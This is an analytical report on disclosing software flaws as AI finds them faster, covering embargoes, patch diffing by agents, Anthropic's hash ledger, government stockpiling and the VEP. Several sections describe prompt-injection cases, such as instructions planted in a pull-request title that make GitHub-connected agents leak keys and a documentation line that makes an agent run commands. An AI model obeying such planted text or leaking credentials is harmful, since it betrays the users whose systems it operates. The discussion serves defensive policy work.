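| How to guard against it | Users can protect themselves before a fix | A hint about where the attack enters |
| How it works | Other vendors can check their own agents, and users can look for past attacks | Most of the work of finding the flaw |
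| The planted line and the command | Anyone can test whether a fix holds | An attack that takes no skill |

Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced flaws soon after reporting them to vendors. Willis (2025), who introduced the policy, promised to name the vendor, the product and the reporting date within about a week of each report, and to hold back technical details until the deadline. Willis called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The policy was mainly meant for companies that build on another vendor's code and need to know that a fix is coming. The entries in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) are very short. One shows only that the team reported a flaw in Apple's "Image Frameworks" on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027.

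Even a product name can help an attacker, as Chainguard's overnight discovery of the PHP flaw showed. Project Zero's notices give less away because the team reports so many flaws that no single entry stands out. Naming an agent narrows the search more than naming an operating system, because an agent is usually a much smaller program. It is also less useful, since usually only the vendor can fix a flaw in an agent, and Willis conceded that the notices may create unwelcome noise in such cases. Naming an agent therefore makes most sense when the notice includes advice that its users can follow.

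The security company Theori published a working exploit when it disclosed the Linux flaw Copy Fail on April 29, 2026. The exploit ran unmodified on Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and most other versions of Linux, according to Schneier on Security (2026). Administrators could use it to test their own machines, but anyone with an ordinary account on a machine could also use it to take that machine over. Much of what administrators needed was already in the description of the flaw. For example, the attack never changes the file on disk, so tools that look for altered files miss it.

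A finder can also give different people different amounts of detail. Anthropic at first limited findings from its Mythos model to Project Glasswing, a programme for selected partners, and later let the partners share them more widely. Financial regulators had privately pressed for this because the programme excluded most of them, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

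### What withholding buys

Withholding a detail protects users only until attackers work it out themselves. If attackers do so at a constant rate μ (mu) per day, keeping the detail back for T days delays them by an average of

[1 − exp(−μT)]/μ

days. With μ at 1% a day, 30 days of silence gain 26 days. If attackers have an even chance of working out the detail on any given day, μ is 0.69 and the same silence gains only 1.4 days.

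μ is usually higher for the flaw than for a working exploit, because an attacker who rediscovers a flaw still has to build the exploit. AI agents are much less reliable at that step. Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CyberBinGym*, gave agents the vulnerable and patched versions of compiled programs, without source code, for 100 real flaws. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6, produced an input that triggered the flaw in 88 cases but a working exploit in only 20. Claude Code with Opus 5 managed 85 and 6, and Kimi Code with Kimi K3 managed 64 and none.

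In the high case from the earlier estimates, a hostile finder has a 41% chance of discovering the flaw within 90 days. If that finder then has a 23% chance of building an exploit, as in these results (20/88), the chance of a hostile exploit is about 9%. In the middle case, the chance of discovery is 7.8% and the chance of an exploit is 1.8%. Moving from the middle case to the high case adds 33 percentage points to the chance that an attacker knows the flaw, but less than 8 to the chance that an attacker can use it.

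A high rediscovery rate is therefore a strong reason to warn users but a weaker reason to publish an exploit. Most users also don't need the exploit, because a good warning lets them do just as much to protect themselves.

The 23% may be too low for a determined attacker. In *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026), the agents exploited 17 of the 38 Android flaws they had triggered, or 45%. At that rate, the 9% would rise to 18%.

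Many agent flaws take almost no extra work to exploit once someone understands them. Turning a memory error in a browser into control of a machine takes substantial engineering, but someone who learns that planted documentation can make an agent run commands can write a malicious line in a minute, then vary the wording until it works. Explaining how an agent flaw works therefore helps attackers more than explaining how a browser flaw works.

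### How a patch discloses the flaw

A patch shows attackers which code the vendor thought was wrong. Jeff Kaufman's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes how Linux developers have long dealt with this by fixing the bug in public without mentioning security, and hoping that nobody notices the change among so many others.

Hyunwoo Kim followed this custom after realising that the fixes for Copy Fail were insufficient. Kim posted a patch and explained its significance only to a closed list of security engineers. Somebody outside the list noticed the change, worked out what it meant and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. Kuan-Ting Chen had also reported the flaw independently, nine hours after Kim. (Copy Fail had just drawn attention to this kind of bug, so nine hours is probably shorter than usual.)

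Kaufman then ran a small test. He gave Kim's change to Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and asked whether it looked like a security patch. All three immediately identified it as one. When he gave them only the changed lines, Gemini's answer was a definite yes, ChatGPT's was probably yes, and Claude's was probably no.

Kaufman ran each model once, had no control group, and warned against reading much into the comparison between models. The lack of a control group matters most, because a model that called every change a security patch would have passed this test. Developers make more than 200 changes to Linux a day. If a model wrongly flagged 5% of ordinary changes, an attacker would have about ten false alarms a day to check, which is manageable, but at 50% there would be about a hundred.

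Shehada and Qian tested whether an AI agent could get all the way from a patch to an attack. They started with 152 Linux flaws that had public fixes and might affect Android. They gave the agent each fix's title, message and code change, but no web search and no ready-made way to trigger the bug. The agent had to attack from an ordinary Android app, with the phone's normal defences switched on.

The agent triggered 38 of the flaws and built verified exploits for 17. Successful exploits took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees. An attacker would also pay for failed attempts, so the real cost per exploit is higher. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones, about 300 times as long as the agent took to build an exploit. That median covers only the eight combinations of flaw and phone fixed during the study, not those still unfixed.

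Google's Android Security Bulletins mentioned only 3 of the 17 exploited flaws, so someone who relied on the bulletins would have missed 14 flaws that an attacker could have found by reading code changes.

Patches for closed-source software disclose less, but they still help attackers. When Wijayadi and colleagues tested Codex on 20 of their tasks, it built 2 exploits without the patched program and 5 with it. The sample is tiny, and the models ran with their safeguards disabled under special-access programmes, so an ordinary customer would probably do worse. Codex repeated only 2 of its 20 earlier successes once the researchers turned on standard protections in the compiled programs.

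### The wait after a patch

Project Zero and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same trend. Silvanovich called zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior", and argued that waiting after a patch puts users at risk by creating "a false sense of secrecy". Schneier took a similar view in September, writing in Schneier on Security (2026) that the window to patch had shrunk to "immediately".

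For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch is available, down from 45. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* explains that the wait is meant to let users install the fix before detailed exploitation information is public. The company may shorten the wait if the details are already known or would help defenders stop ongoing attacks. It may extend the wait if the fix is unusually hard to deploy or the flaw affects unusually many systems.

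Assuming zero delay between a patch and an exploit makes sense for someone deciding how fast to install an update, because being wrong means a break-in. It is a weaker reason to publish an exploit alongside the patch. Suppose attackers have a 50% chance each day of exploiting any given patch in the easiest fifth, roughly the share that Codex managed, and a 1% daily chance for each of the rest. Withholding the exploit for 30 days would then delay attackers by 21 days on average, almost entirely because of the flaws that are hard to exploit. The split is invented, and a persistent attacker would do better than one benchmark run, but the average delay would be near zero only if models could exploit nearly every patch quickly.

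One compromise is for the vendor to explain the flaw when the patch comes out, but for the working exploit to stay private until most users have updated. The explanation helps administrators decide how urgently to install the patch, and it gives capable attackers little they couldn't learn from the code.

Anthropic may intend its policy to work something like this, but it is hard to tell. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck points out two rules that seem to conflict. Under one, Anthropic shares details with defenders at the deadline or when a patch is released, whichever comes first. Under the other, it waits after the patch before publishing "full technical details". Garrity was writing about the older version of the policy, but the new version keeps both rules, with shorter periods, and doesn't explain how the two kinds of detail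 differ.

### Proving a finding without revealing it

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic couldn't safely describe those flaws but wanted people to believe it had found them, so it published hash commitments.

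A hash function turns a document into a string of fixed length. The same document always produces the same string, any change to the document produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly recover a long, detailed document from its string. A finder can publish the string now and the document later, and anyone can then check that they match.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how the company uses this. For each finding, it writes a document containing the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a separate hash of the proof of concept. It publishes the document's hash, computed with a standard function called SHA-3-512, and reveals more in stages:

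| Stage | What the public sees |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainer hears of the flaw | The hash and the commitment date |
| After Anthropic sends the report | Also the status, severity ratings and discovery date |
| After the disclosure period ends | Also the project and type of bug, and normally the document behind the hash |

A matching hash shows that Anthropic had written the document by the time the hash appeared. It doesn't show that the flaw is real or when Anthropic found it, because the commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the hash. Hashes also can't reveal rediscovery, because two people who find the same flaw will describe it in different words and their hashes won't match.

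A bare hash gives defenders less than the lowest rung of the ladder, since it doesn't tell them what kind of software is at risk. Its main use is to hold the finder to account, which depends on the finder eventually publishing the documents. About three weeks after the ledger launched, Garrity counted 27 fixed findings on it and ten that had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline without disclosure. By November 2 the ledger had 7,349 entries, according to Anthropic (2026). The company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%, so the public won't be able to check most of the hashes for some time.

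Garrity also found several entries where the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, so the maintainers or another researcher may have found those flaws first. Readers of the ledger could notice this only because Anthropic had published the dates.

### Bounties without advisories

The vendor of a hosted agent doesn't have to release a patch, so it can keep a flaw secret long after fixing it. This protects users if nobody exploited the flaw before the fix. If somebody did, silence leaves the victims with no reason to check their logs or replace stolen keys.

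Aonan Guan's Comment and Control attacks, which stole keys from agents connected to GitHub, show why users may need to be told about a flaw. Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, for The Register, that an attacker could plant instructions in the title of a proposed code change, collect the keys, change the title back to something harmless and delete the agent's message. The project's owner might see nothing unusual afterwards.

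All three vendors paid for the findings, but none had assigned a CVE or published an advisory when Lyons reported on them on April 15, 2026. They responded to Guan as follows:

| Product | Bounty | Reason or position stated | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | $100 | Not designed to resist prompt injection | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
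| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | $1,337 | None reported | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | $500 | A known architectural limitation | None reported; said it was exploring further restrictions |

None of them answered The Register's questions, so we can only infer their reasons for not publishing advisories from what they told Guan. GitHub first closed his report, saying that the issue was known, that it posed no significant risk, and that GitHub couldn't reproduce it. GitHub reopened the report after Guan showed from Copilot's code that the company had built filters to prevent this kind of theft (*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026)).

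A vendor may have reason not to call a design limitation a bug, but it should still tell users about it. Anthropic rated its own case 9.4 out of 10 for severity. Its new documentation advised people to use the tool only on trusted code changes and to require approval for outside contributors. The advice was sound, but people who had already installed the tool had little reason to reread the page. Guan told Lyons that some users were pinned to a vulnerable version and might never learn of it.

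Without a CVE, vulnerability scanners won't flag the flaw and security teams have nothing to track. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* links the vendors' reluctance to the lack of an established framework for disclosing agent flaws. Advisories usually name a safe version, which is difficult here because the fixes were partial. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different text, and that Google's change left the agent with the same tools. But a vendor can write in the advisory that no version is fully safe and list the settings that reduce the risk.

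Anthropic's fix was also public. It forbids the agent from running a command that lists active programs, so anyone who read the code change could guess that the list exposed secrets. An attacker who followed code changes could therefore have learned more than a user who waited for an advisory.

Vendors have been more open in other cases. After Elad Meged's team at Novee Security reported its attacks on coding agents, Anthropic assigned CVE-2026-54316, and OpenAI documented the file that Novee had used as an untrusted input (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). Anthropic may have been more open this time because it could point to patches, which make a flaw easier to fit into the usual system.

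### Flaws with no complete fix

Prompt injection has no known complete fix. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that it was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives a technical reason in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. A programmer can mark a piece of input as data so that a database never treats it as an instruction. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token from all the text it has received. A researcher who promises to stay silent until the vendor fixes prompt injection may therefore never be able to publish.

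Many researchers publish the type of attack and the defence but hold back attack text that works against real products. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which covers planted instructions that wait for a trigger, gives overall success rates but no working attack on any named product. The team is withholding its dataset and product-specific details until every affected vendor has had time to respond. It offers its detector and a generator of attack templates to vetted researchers.

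The case for withholding an attack's text is that effective attacks are rare and work widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Only 8,648 succeeded, or about one in 31. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, the rate was one in 200. Anyone who copies a successful attack avoids the failed attempts needed to find it. Some strategies also worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on several families of models, so publishing one text could endanger users of products whose makers don't know about the attack.

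He and Zharmagambetov released only 95 of the successful attacks. All 95 had worked against Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, and none had worked against any closed model.

The same numbers can also be used to argue against withholding details. A program that can make a thousand tries a day needs only about five hours to make two hundred, unless the vendor notices and blocks it. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), which describes a way around GPT-5.4's safeguards, argues that anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack, so hiding the method achieves little. The researchers told OpenAI first, then published their prompt templates with the harmful content removed.

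Defenders also need realistic attacks to test against. A collection of attacks that fails against every closed model is a weak test of those models. Giving the stronger attacks to vetted researchers helps, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source agent may not know whom to ask or may not qualify.

*ADVERSA* (2026) shows how withholding can go wrong. Its author withheld the exact prompts that had beaten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reasoning that the precise wording could help attackers. But the author didn't notify the three companies either, because the general techniques were already well known. If the wording was useful enough to keep from attackers, the companies could probably have used it to improve their defences.

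Johann Rehberger took the opposite approach in August 2025, publishing a series of agent flaws day after day with the attacks included. One of them made the coding agent OpenHands download and run malware. *The Summer of Johann*, on Simon Willison's Weblog, points out that Rehberger had used the same attack against Anthropic's Claude Computer Use in October 2024. The attack text evidently worked on more than one product, which is a reason to withhold such texts. But it also worked ten months after its first use, so the makers of other agents need to be told about an attack directly, because publishing it does not ensure that they will defend against it.

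Withholding the exact text of an attack on an AI agent gains defenders less time than withholding an ordinary exploit, but it does them little harm if every affected vendor receives a copy. Withholding the type of attack and the defence does much more harm, because users then can't protect themselves.

For the documentation flaw, the researcher could publish the agent's name, a warning that text in a project's documentation can make it run commands, recommended settings that prevent this, and the attack's success rate over a stated number of tries. The researcher would send the planted line privately to the vendor and to the makers of any other agents it works on. Since no patch will determine when to publish the line, the researcher should choose a date, perhaps 90 days later, to test it again on current versions. If it fails on all of them, publishing it gives testers an example at little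 risk. If it still works on several products, a renewed warning that names them would help users more than publishing the line.

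## Stockpiling by governments and AI labs

A stockpile is a set of flaws that an organisation knows about and deliberately does not report. A government that wants to use these flaws to break into computers may prefer that the vendor never learns of them. The stockpile keeps its value only while nobody else finds the same flaws. AI labs face a related problem because their models now find thousands of flaws, much faster than anyone fixes them.

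### How quickly a stockpile decays

Suppose an agency holds 100 secret flaws and adds no more. At RAND's yearly rediscovery rate of 5.76%, about 94 are still unknown to others after a year. If others find a third of the remaining flaws every 90 days, as in the middle case used earlier, about 19 are still unknown after a year. Others have found half of the stockpile after about 12 years at the first rate and about five months at the second.

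Both calculations assume a constant hazard, an assumption that matters more over several years than over an embargo. The table adds RAND's results for flaws followed from the day of discovery and the gamma curve, which accounts for some flaws being easier to find than others.

| Assumption | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, yearly rate for a mixed stockpile | 94 | 74 | 12 years |
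| RAND, flaws followed from discovery | 79 | 51 | 5 years |
| One third in 90 days, constant hazard | 19 | 0 | 5 months |
| One third in 90 days, gamma with k = 1 | 33 | 9 | 6 months |
| One third in 90 days, gamma with k = 0.5 | 41 | 19 | 7 months |

In the last row, the agency loses 59 flaws in the first year but only 11 in the second, because the remaining flaws are mostly hard to find. An old stockpile may therefore decay slowly even when people quickly rediscover new flaws. But its owner could lose many of the remaining flaws at once if a stronger model makes them easy to find.

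It also matters who the other finder is. If a fifth of finders are hostile, then of the 81 flaws that others find within a year at the fast constant rate, honest people find about 65 first and attackers find about 16 first. The agency loses the use of the 65 once vendors patch them. The 16 are worse for the public, because attackers can use flaws that the agency could have had fixed. At RAND's rate, honest people find about five first and attackers about one.

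None of these rates includes theft, which can expose a whole stockpile in a day. Herr and colleagues cite the Shadow Brokers, a group that released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of the leaked flaws made the WannaCry worm possible.

### How many flaws an agency can keep in stock

AI also helps the agency find new flaws. If it adds I flaws a year and others find its existing ones at a yearly hazard of λ, the stock eventually levels off at

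S = I/λ

At RAND's rediscovery rate, λ is 0.059 a year, so finding ten new flaws a year would eventually support a stock of about 170. If a third of flaws are rediscovered every 90 days, λ is 1.64 a year, and ten new flaws a year would support a stock of about six. Maintaining a stock of 170 at that rate would take about 280 new flaws a year.

A government can afford to find enough flaws. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost about $1,270 per validated flaw, so finding 280 would cost about $360,000. Many would be useless for an operation without a working exploit. If agents can build one for 23% of flaws, as Codex did in the test by Wijayadi and colleagues, the agency would need to find about 1,230 flaws, which would cost $1.6 million before the expense of building the exploits.

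If better tools speed up everyone's searching equally, I and λ rise by the same factor, so the stock stays the same size but the flaws in it are younger on average. An agency's stock grows only if its own searching improves faster than everyone else's.

Some evidence suggests that the supply of exploits was already tight before the latest AI models. *Crash exploit and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compared how the United States and China acquire zero-days, which are flaws that have no fix because the vendor doesn't know of them. It found that zero-days were becoming harder and more expensive to exploit, and that suppliers faced "feast-or-famine" contract cycles. Middlemen raised prices further in the United States and its closest intelligence allies, while China's domestic supply was much larger than America's. AI may since have made flaws cheaper to find, but it has helped less with producing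 the exploits that governments buy.

The cryptographer Matthew Green expects AI to reduce the supply of exploits available to governments. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, Green argues that technology companies could use AI to search their own software continuously and patch flaws before anyone turns them into hacking tools. Police and intelligence agencies that buy such tools to get around encryption would then have fewer flaws to buy. In the formula, I falls and λ rises, and both changes shrink the stock.

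The supply of flaws in AI agents is unlikely to run out soon. AI models can reduce it only if vendors fix the flaws the models find, and most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known patch. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws, particularly in young products such as AI agents.

### Using a flaw sooner or reporting it sooner

An agency has more reason to use a flaw now if the flaw is likely to become known soon. Suppose it could use a flaw against a foreign target today or wait a year for a better opportunity. At RAND's rate, the flaw has a 94% chance of still being secret in a year, so waiting makes sense if the later operation is worth at least 6% more. At the fast rate, the chance is 19%, and the later operation has to be worth about five times as much. Using the flaw can also reveal it, because the target may notice the attack and work out how it worked.

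Fast decay can also be a reason to report. Let u be the value of one day of secret use, and H the harm done if a hostile finder gets the flaw before an honest one does. If the agency keeps the flaw until somebody else finds it, it can expect 1/λ days of use. The chance that this other finder is hostile is h, however long it takes. Reporting immediately is then better if

h × H > u/λ

Faster rediscovery shrinks the right side without changing the left. If h is 20%, the harm from a hostile party finding the flaw has to exceed the value of 84 years of secret use at RAND's rediscovery rate, but only three years at the fast rate.

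The calculation treats H as fixed, which is reasonable for a worm that does its damage in a day. If attackers instead spy quietly until an honest finder stops them, faster rediscovery also shortens the spying. H then shrinks along with u/λ, and the speed of rediscovery no longer affects the choice. So AI strengthens the case for reporting most when a flaw could do a lot of damage quickly.

An agency may also use the flaw for a few weeks and then report it. The vendor gets the report later than it should, but much earlier than if the agency had kept the flaw secret until it stopped working.

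### The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process

In the United States, agencies are supposed to decide whether to disclose or withhold a vulnerability through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where "equities" means each agency's interests. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works. An agency that discovers a zero-day submits a description and recommends disclosing or withholding it. The VEP secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which include the CIA, the NSA, and the departments of Justice, Energy and State. Those agencies have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they disagree, a review board votes.

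If the board votes to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. If the board votes to withhold it, the board reviews the flaw again after a year, or sooner if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it. The board can also choose something in between, such as telling only certain organisations or limiting how agencies may use the flaw.

The government wrote the first charter in 2010 but kept the process classified until 2014, when it revealed the process while denying a report that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for years. A 2017 revision prioritized the public's interest and the security of critical systems unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. One factor in deciding whether to disclose a flaw is the risk to critical infrastructure and the general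 public. Herr and colleagues also call the likelihood of rediscovery an important factor.

Two kinds of flaw are exempt from review: those that agencies bought under a non-disclosure agreement and those that a foreign government shared under a memorandum of understanding. Sellers want non-disclosure agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to several customers, so the first exemption covers flaws that other buyers may already have.

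The latest official figures are for the 2023 fiscal year. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that 39 flaws were disclosed to vendors or the public. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws the board had kept secret in earlier years and then reconsidered. The office doesn't know how many have been patched because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

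The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws kept secret, so we can't tell how often the government withholds them. Officials have said in the past that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review. If that held for the 29 new disclosures, the board kept about three new flaws in 2023 and released ten old ones, so the stockpile of reviewed flaws shrank. If the stockpile didn't shrink, the board disclosed well under 90% of new submissions. Both calculations leave out the exempt flaws.

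Zero Day notes that if the board released the ten reconsidered flaws because others had begun exploiting them, the public would learn something about how often others find the same flaws as the government. But the government has published neither its reasons for releasing them nor how many years it held each one.

A yearly review is far too slow if AI has pushed rediscovery anywhere near the fast rate. At that rate, others would find 81 of 100 flaws between reviews instead of six. To keep the number at six, the board would have to reconsider every flaw about every 13 days. The rule about known exploitation helps only when somebody notices the attacks.

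### What RAND and Herr's team concluded about keeping flaws

The two 2017 studies pointed towards different policies. Ablon and Bogart thought stockpiling could benefit organisations focused on attack, while defenders would want to disclose and patch a flaw as soon as they found it. FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017) quotes both sides of their argument. A low collision rate could mean flaws are very hard to find, in which case keeping one puts few people at risk. It could also mean flaws are so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one. Reporting one would then do little to stop an adversary, who could use another.

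But the collision rate isn't zero, and a collision could do severe damage. RAND therefore suggested that the best policy may be to keep a flaw only when confident that nobody else will find it, and to disclose the rest.

In 2017 agencies could not use that rule with much confidence to choose which flaws to keep, because RAND had found no characteristic of a flaw that predicted a long or short life. An agency can now roughly estimate how easy a flaw is to find by having current AI models search the product without hints, though the next model may easily find one that they all miss.

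Clary read the RAND results as support for the government. If the flaws the government held resembled those RAND studied, prompt disclosure had fairly little benefit, and a well-run process might disclose very little. Disclosure also has drawbacks that the collision rate doesn't measure, such as wasted labour and clues about secret operations. Clary concluded that agencies "may be stockpiling just enough". This argument depends on the 5.7% figure and is much weaker at the first-year rate of 14% to 21% that the same data support.

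Herr and colleagues drew the opposite lesson from their higher rates. Herr told CyberScoop that agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more aggressively. The July 2017 abstract of the paper's first version estimated that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for "up to one-third" of all zero-days detected in use each year.

Herr and Schneier (2017) called that estimate a thought experiment "at best" and removed it in October. Their paper *What You See Is What You Get* explains that they had applied their rediscovery rates to a Columbia University estimate that the NSA held 50 to 250 flaws, then assumed that half of the rediscovered flaws would be unusable or in friendly or neutral hands. With the original rates of 15% to 20%, this gives between about 4 and 25 flaws a year, which is a wide range. The more serious problem was that nobody outside the government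 knows whether its flaws resemble bugs in Chrome and Android.

The recommendation to re-examine the government's standards remained. It rests on the weaker but safer claim that people rediscover flaws at a higher rate than the 1% to 9% that earlier research reported.

(The revised paper has one small piece of evidence about actual NSA flaws. Of five serious flaws in a Shadow Brokers leak, someone else had already used one, and the vendor had patched it. That is a rate of 20%, but with only five cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. Nobody knows how the leaked flaws compare with the rest of the stockpile either.)

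### The 2026 case for replacing the process

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States should move beyond the VEP, because AI will discover so many flaws that the government must change how it decides which ones to keep for offensive operations. Both have long experience of the VEP. Michael Daniel was President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, and Jason Healey of Columbia University has studied the government's stockpile for years. They do not object to government hacking itself, but they note that the NSA's own hackers considered some flaws so dangerous that they wanted to tell the vendors.

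The number of flaws alone makes their case plausible. The process disclosed 39 flaws in a year, fewer than one a week. OpenAI found 948 in its single kernel run. If an agency found that many and submitted them all over a year, the other agencies would have to assess almost four every working day, with five days to assess each one. They would probably approve most recommendations without much thought, or leave flaws in a queue while others found them.

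The government could handle the volume by disclosing flaws by default and reviewing only those that an agency specifically asks to keep. Healey warned in Zero Day's article that under the Trump administration the default could instead become keeping flaws unless there is a reason to disclose them. The VEP is mostly policy rather than law, so a president can change it, although the administration would have to notify the congressional intelligence committees.

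### Gold Eagle and its critics

The government has also begun to collect flaws for defensive purposes. On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to coordinate how flaws in critical infrastructure are found, validated and repaired. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it, and companies take part voluntarily, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The broadcaster KRDO reported that AI and security companies, banks and utilities will use the platform.

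Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026) reports that the executive order creating the Gold Eagle clearinghouse made the director of the NSA a member. Gold Eagle's tasks include coordinating scans so that participants don't duplicate each other's work. It could become the best source of data on rediscovery so far, because if several labs report what they find and when, its staff can count how many found the same flaw and how much time passed between discoveries. No one has announced plans to publish such figures.

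Before the launch, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, objected that the order's 30-day window would make it normal for labs to notify the government before the people who defend the affected systems, and would leave the large number of reports to channels built for human researchers. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, reported that some experts thought the government's promises were overblown, though the programme might help organisations decide what to patch first.

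According to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share the flaws they find. Companies have reason to hesitate, because the NSA both defends systems and breaks into them. No published account shows that the NSA uses Gold Eagle's reports for attacks, but a public rule forbidding agencies to do so would remove much of the doubt.

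Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches GOLD EAGLE AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) lists the protection of sensitive flaw data among the questions the launch left open. A central collection of unpatched flaws is attractive to thieves, whatever its owners intend, and every new participant could leak it. Gold Eagle could reduce this risk by deleting technical details once a vendor has confirmed a report.

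### How a lab's lead keeps its finds private

An AI lab that sells agents receives reports of flaws in them, and it can also find flaws in other companies' software. It may also own an unreleased model that is better at finding flaws than any model outsiders can use. If only that model can find a certain flaw, the flaw will probably stay private until another model can find it too.

We can represent this with a low hazard λ₀ while the lead lasts and a higher one, λ₁, afterwards. If the lead lasts L days, the chance that someone else has found the flaw by a later day T is

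P(T) = 1 − exp[−λ₀L − λ₁(T − L)]

The table uses RAND's yearly rate during the lead and one third in 90 days after it. The lengths of the leads are invented.

| Length of the lead | Found by others within 90 days | Within 180 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 56% | 81% |
| 4 months | 1.5% | 25% | 67% |
| 8 months | 1.5% | 2.9% | 45% |

A four-month lead protects a 90-day embargo almost completely but does little for someone who wants to keep a flaw secret for a year. The lead also ends for every flaw at once, so if a lab had a thousand unfixed flaws, the risk of rediscovery would jump for most of them in the same week.

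There is little evidence on how long such leads last. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a joint evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, by British and American government institutes. Kimi K3 performed significantly below the latest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests, but above GLM-5.2, an earlier open-weight model. A researcher has nevertheless used Kimi K3 to find new flaws in real software. People can search for flaws with an open-weight model without the monitoring an AI company might apply.

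A gap in test scores doesn't directly show how many months one model is behind another, and the gap varies by task. In the test by Wijayadi and colleagues, Kimi K3 came much closer to the leading agent at triggering flaws than at exploiting them, so open-weight models may catch up at finding flaws well before they catch up at exploiting them. Cheap models also found most of the flaws on AISLE's list, though the test specified which files to read. When a lab's best model finds a flaw, the lab should not assume that other people's models can't find it.

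A lab's lead over other labs is probably shorter than its lead over open-weight models, and outsiders cannot measure it because rival labs also have unreleased models. The lead over open-weight models is more relevant to hostile use by ordinary criminals, but a foreign intelligence service might have access to better models.

A lab also shortens its own lead whenever it releases a model. KRDO reported that some AI companies have delayed the wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners could patch first. During a 90-day delay, vendors would fix 95% of flaws if they take 30 days on average to fix one, and 63% if they take 90 days. They would fix only about 42% at the rate at which agent vendors fixed the symlink flaws that Wiz reported.

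### Anthropic's backlog

Anthropic's ledger shows that a lab can accumulate many unpatched flaws even while trying to get them fixed. If every report has an entry, about 2,260 of the findings listed by November 2, 2026 had not yet reached a maintainer. Another 4,460 had reached one, but Anthropic knew of no patch.

Anthropic says it intends to report the flaws, so they are not a stockpile in the usual sense. It is probably delaying some reports deliberately to avoid overloading maintainers. But maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them, and Anthropic's intentions don't affect how fast others find those flaws. The risk of waiting depends on how far Anthropic's model is ahead of others. If the 2,260 flaws wait another 30 days, hostile finders would discover about 60 of them in the middle case, and about two if nobody else's model can find them yet.

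For serious flaws that have passed its old 90-day deadline, Anthropic gave maintainers 30 more days before it puts the reports on its dashboard, so those flaws will stay unpublished for at least 120 days. The company didn't say how many there are.

The extension is hard to reconcile with the reasoning in the same announcement. Anthropic wrote that a 90-day window made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, and that "We no longer believe it can". Still, 30 more days are defensible if the warning prompts maintainers to act. If publishing before a fix does about as much harm as a hostile discovery, the extension is worthwhile if it gives each flaw at least a 2.7% chance of a fix in the middle case, or 16% in the high case. A second extension would be harder to justify, because the first would have shown that the maintainers can't or won't act.

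### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The agency also reportedly wanted a small team to do any further research in coordination with it. The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public.

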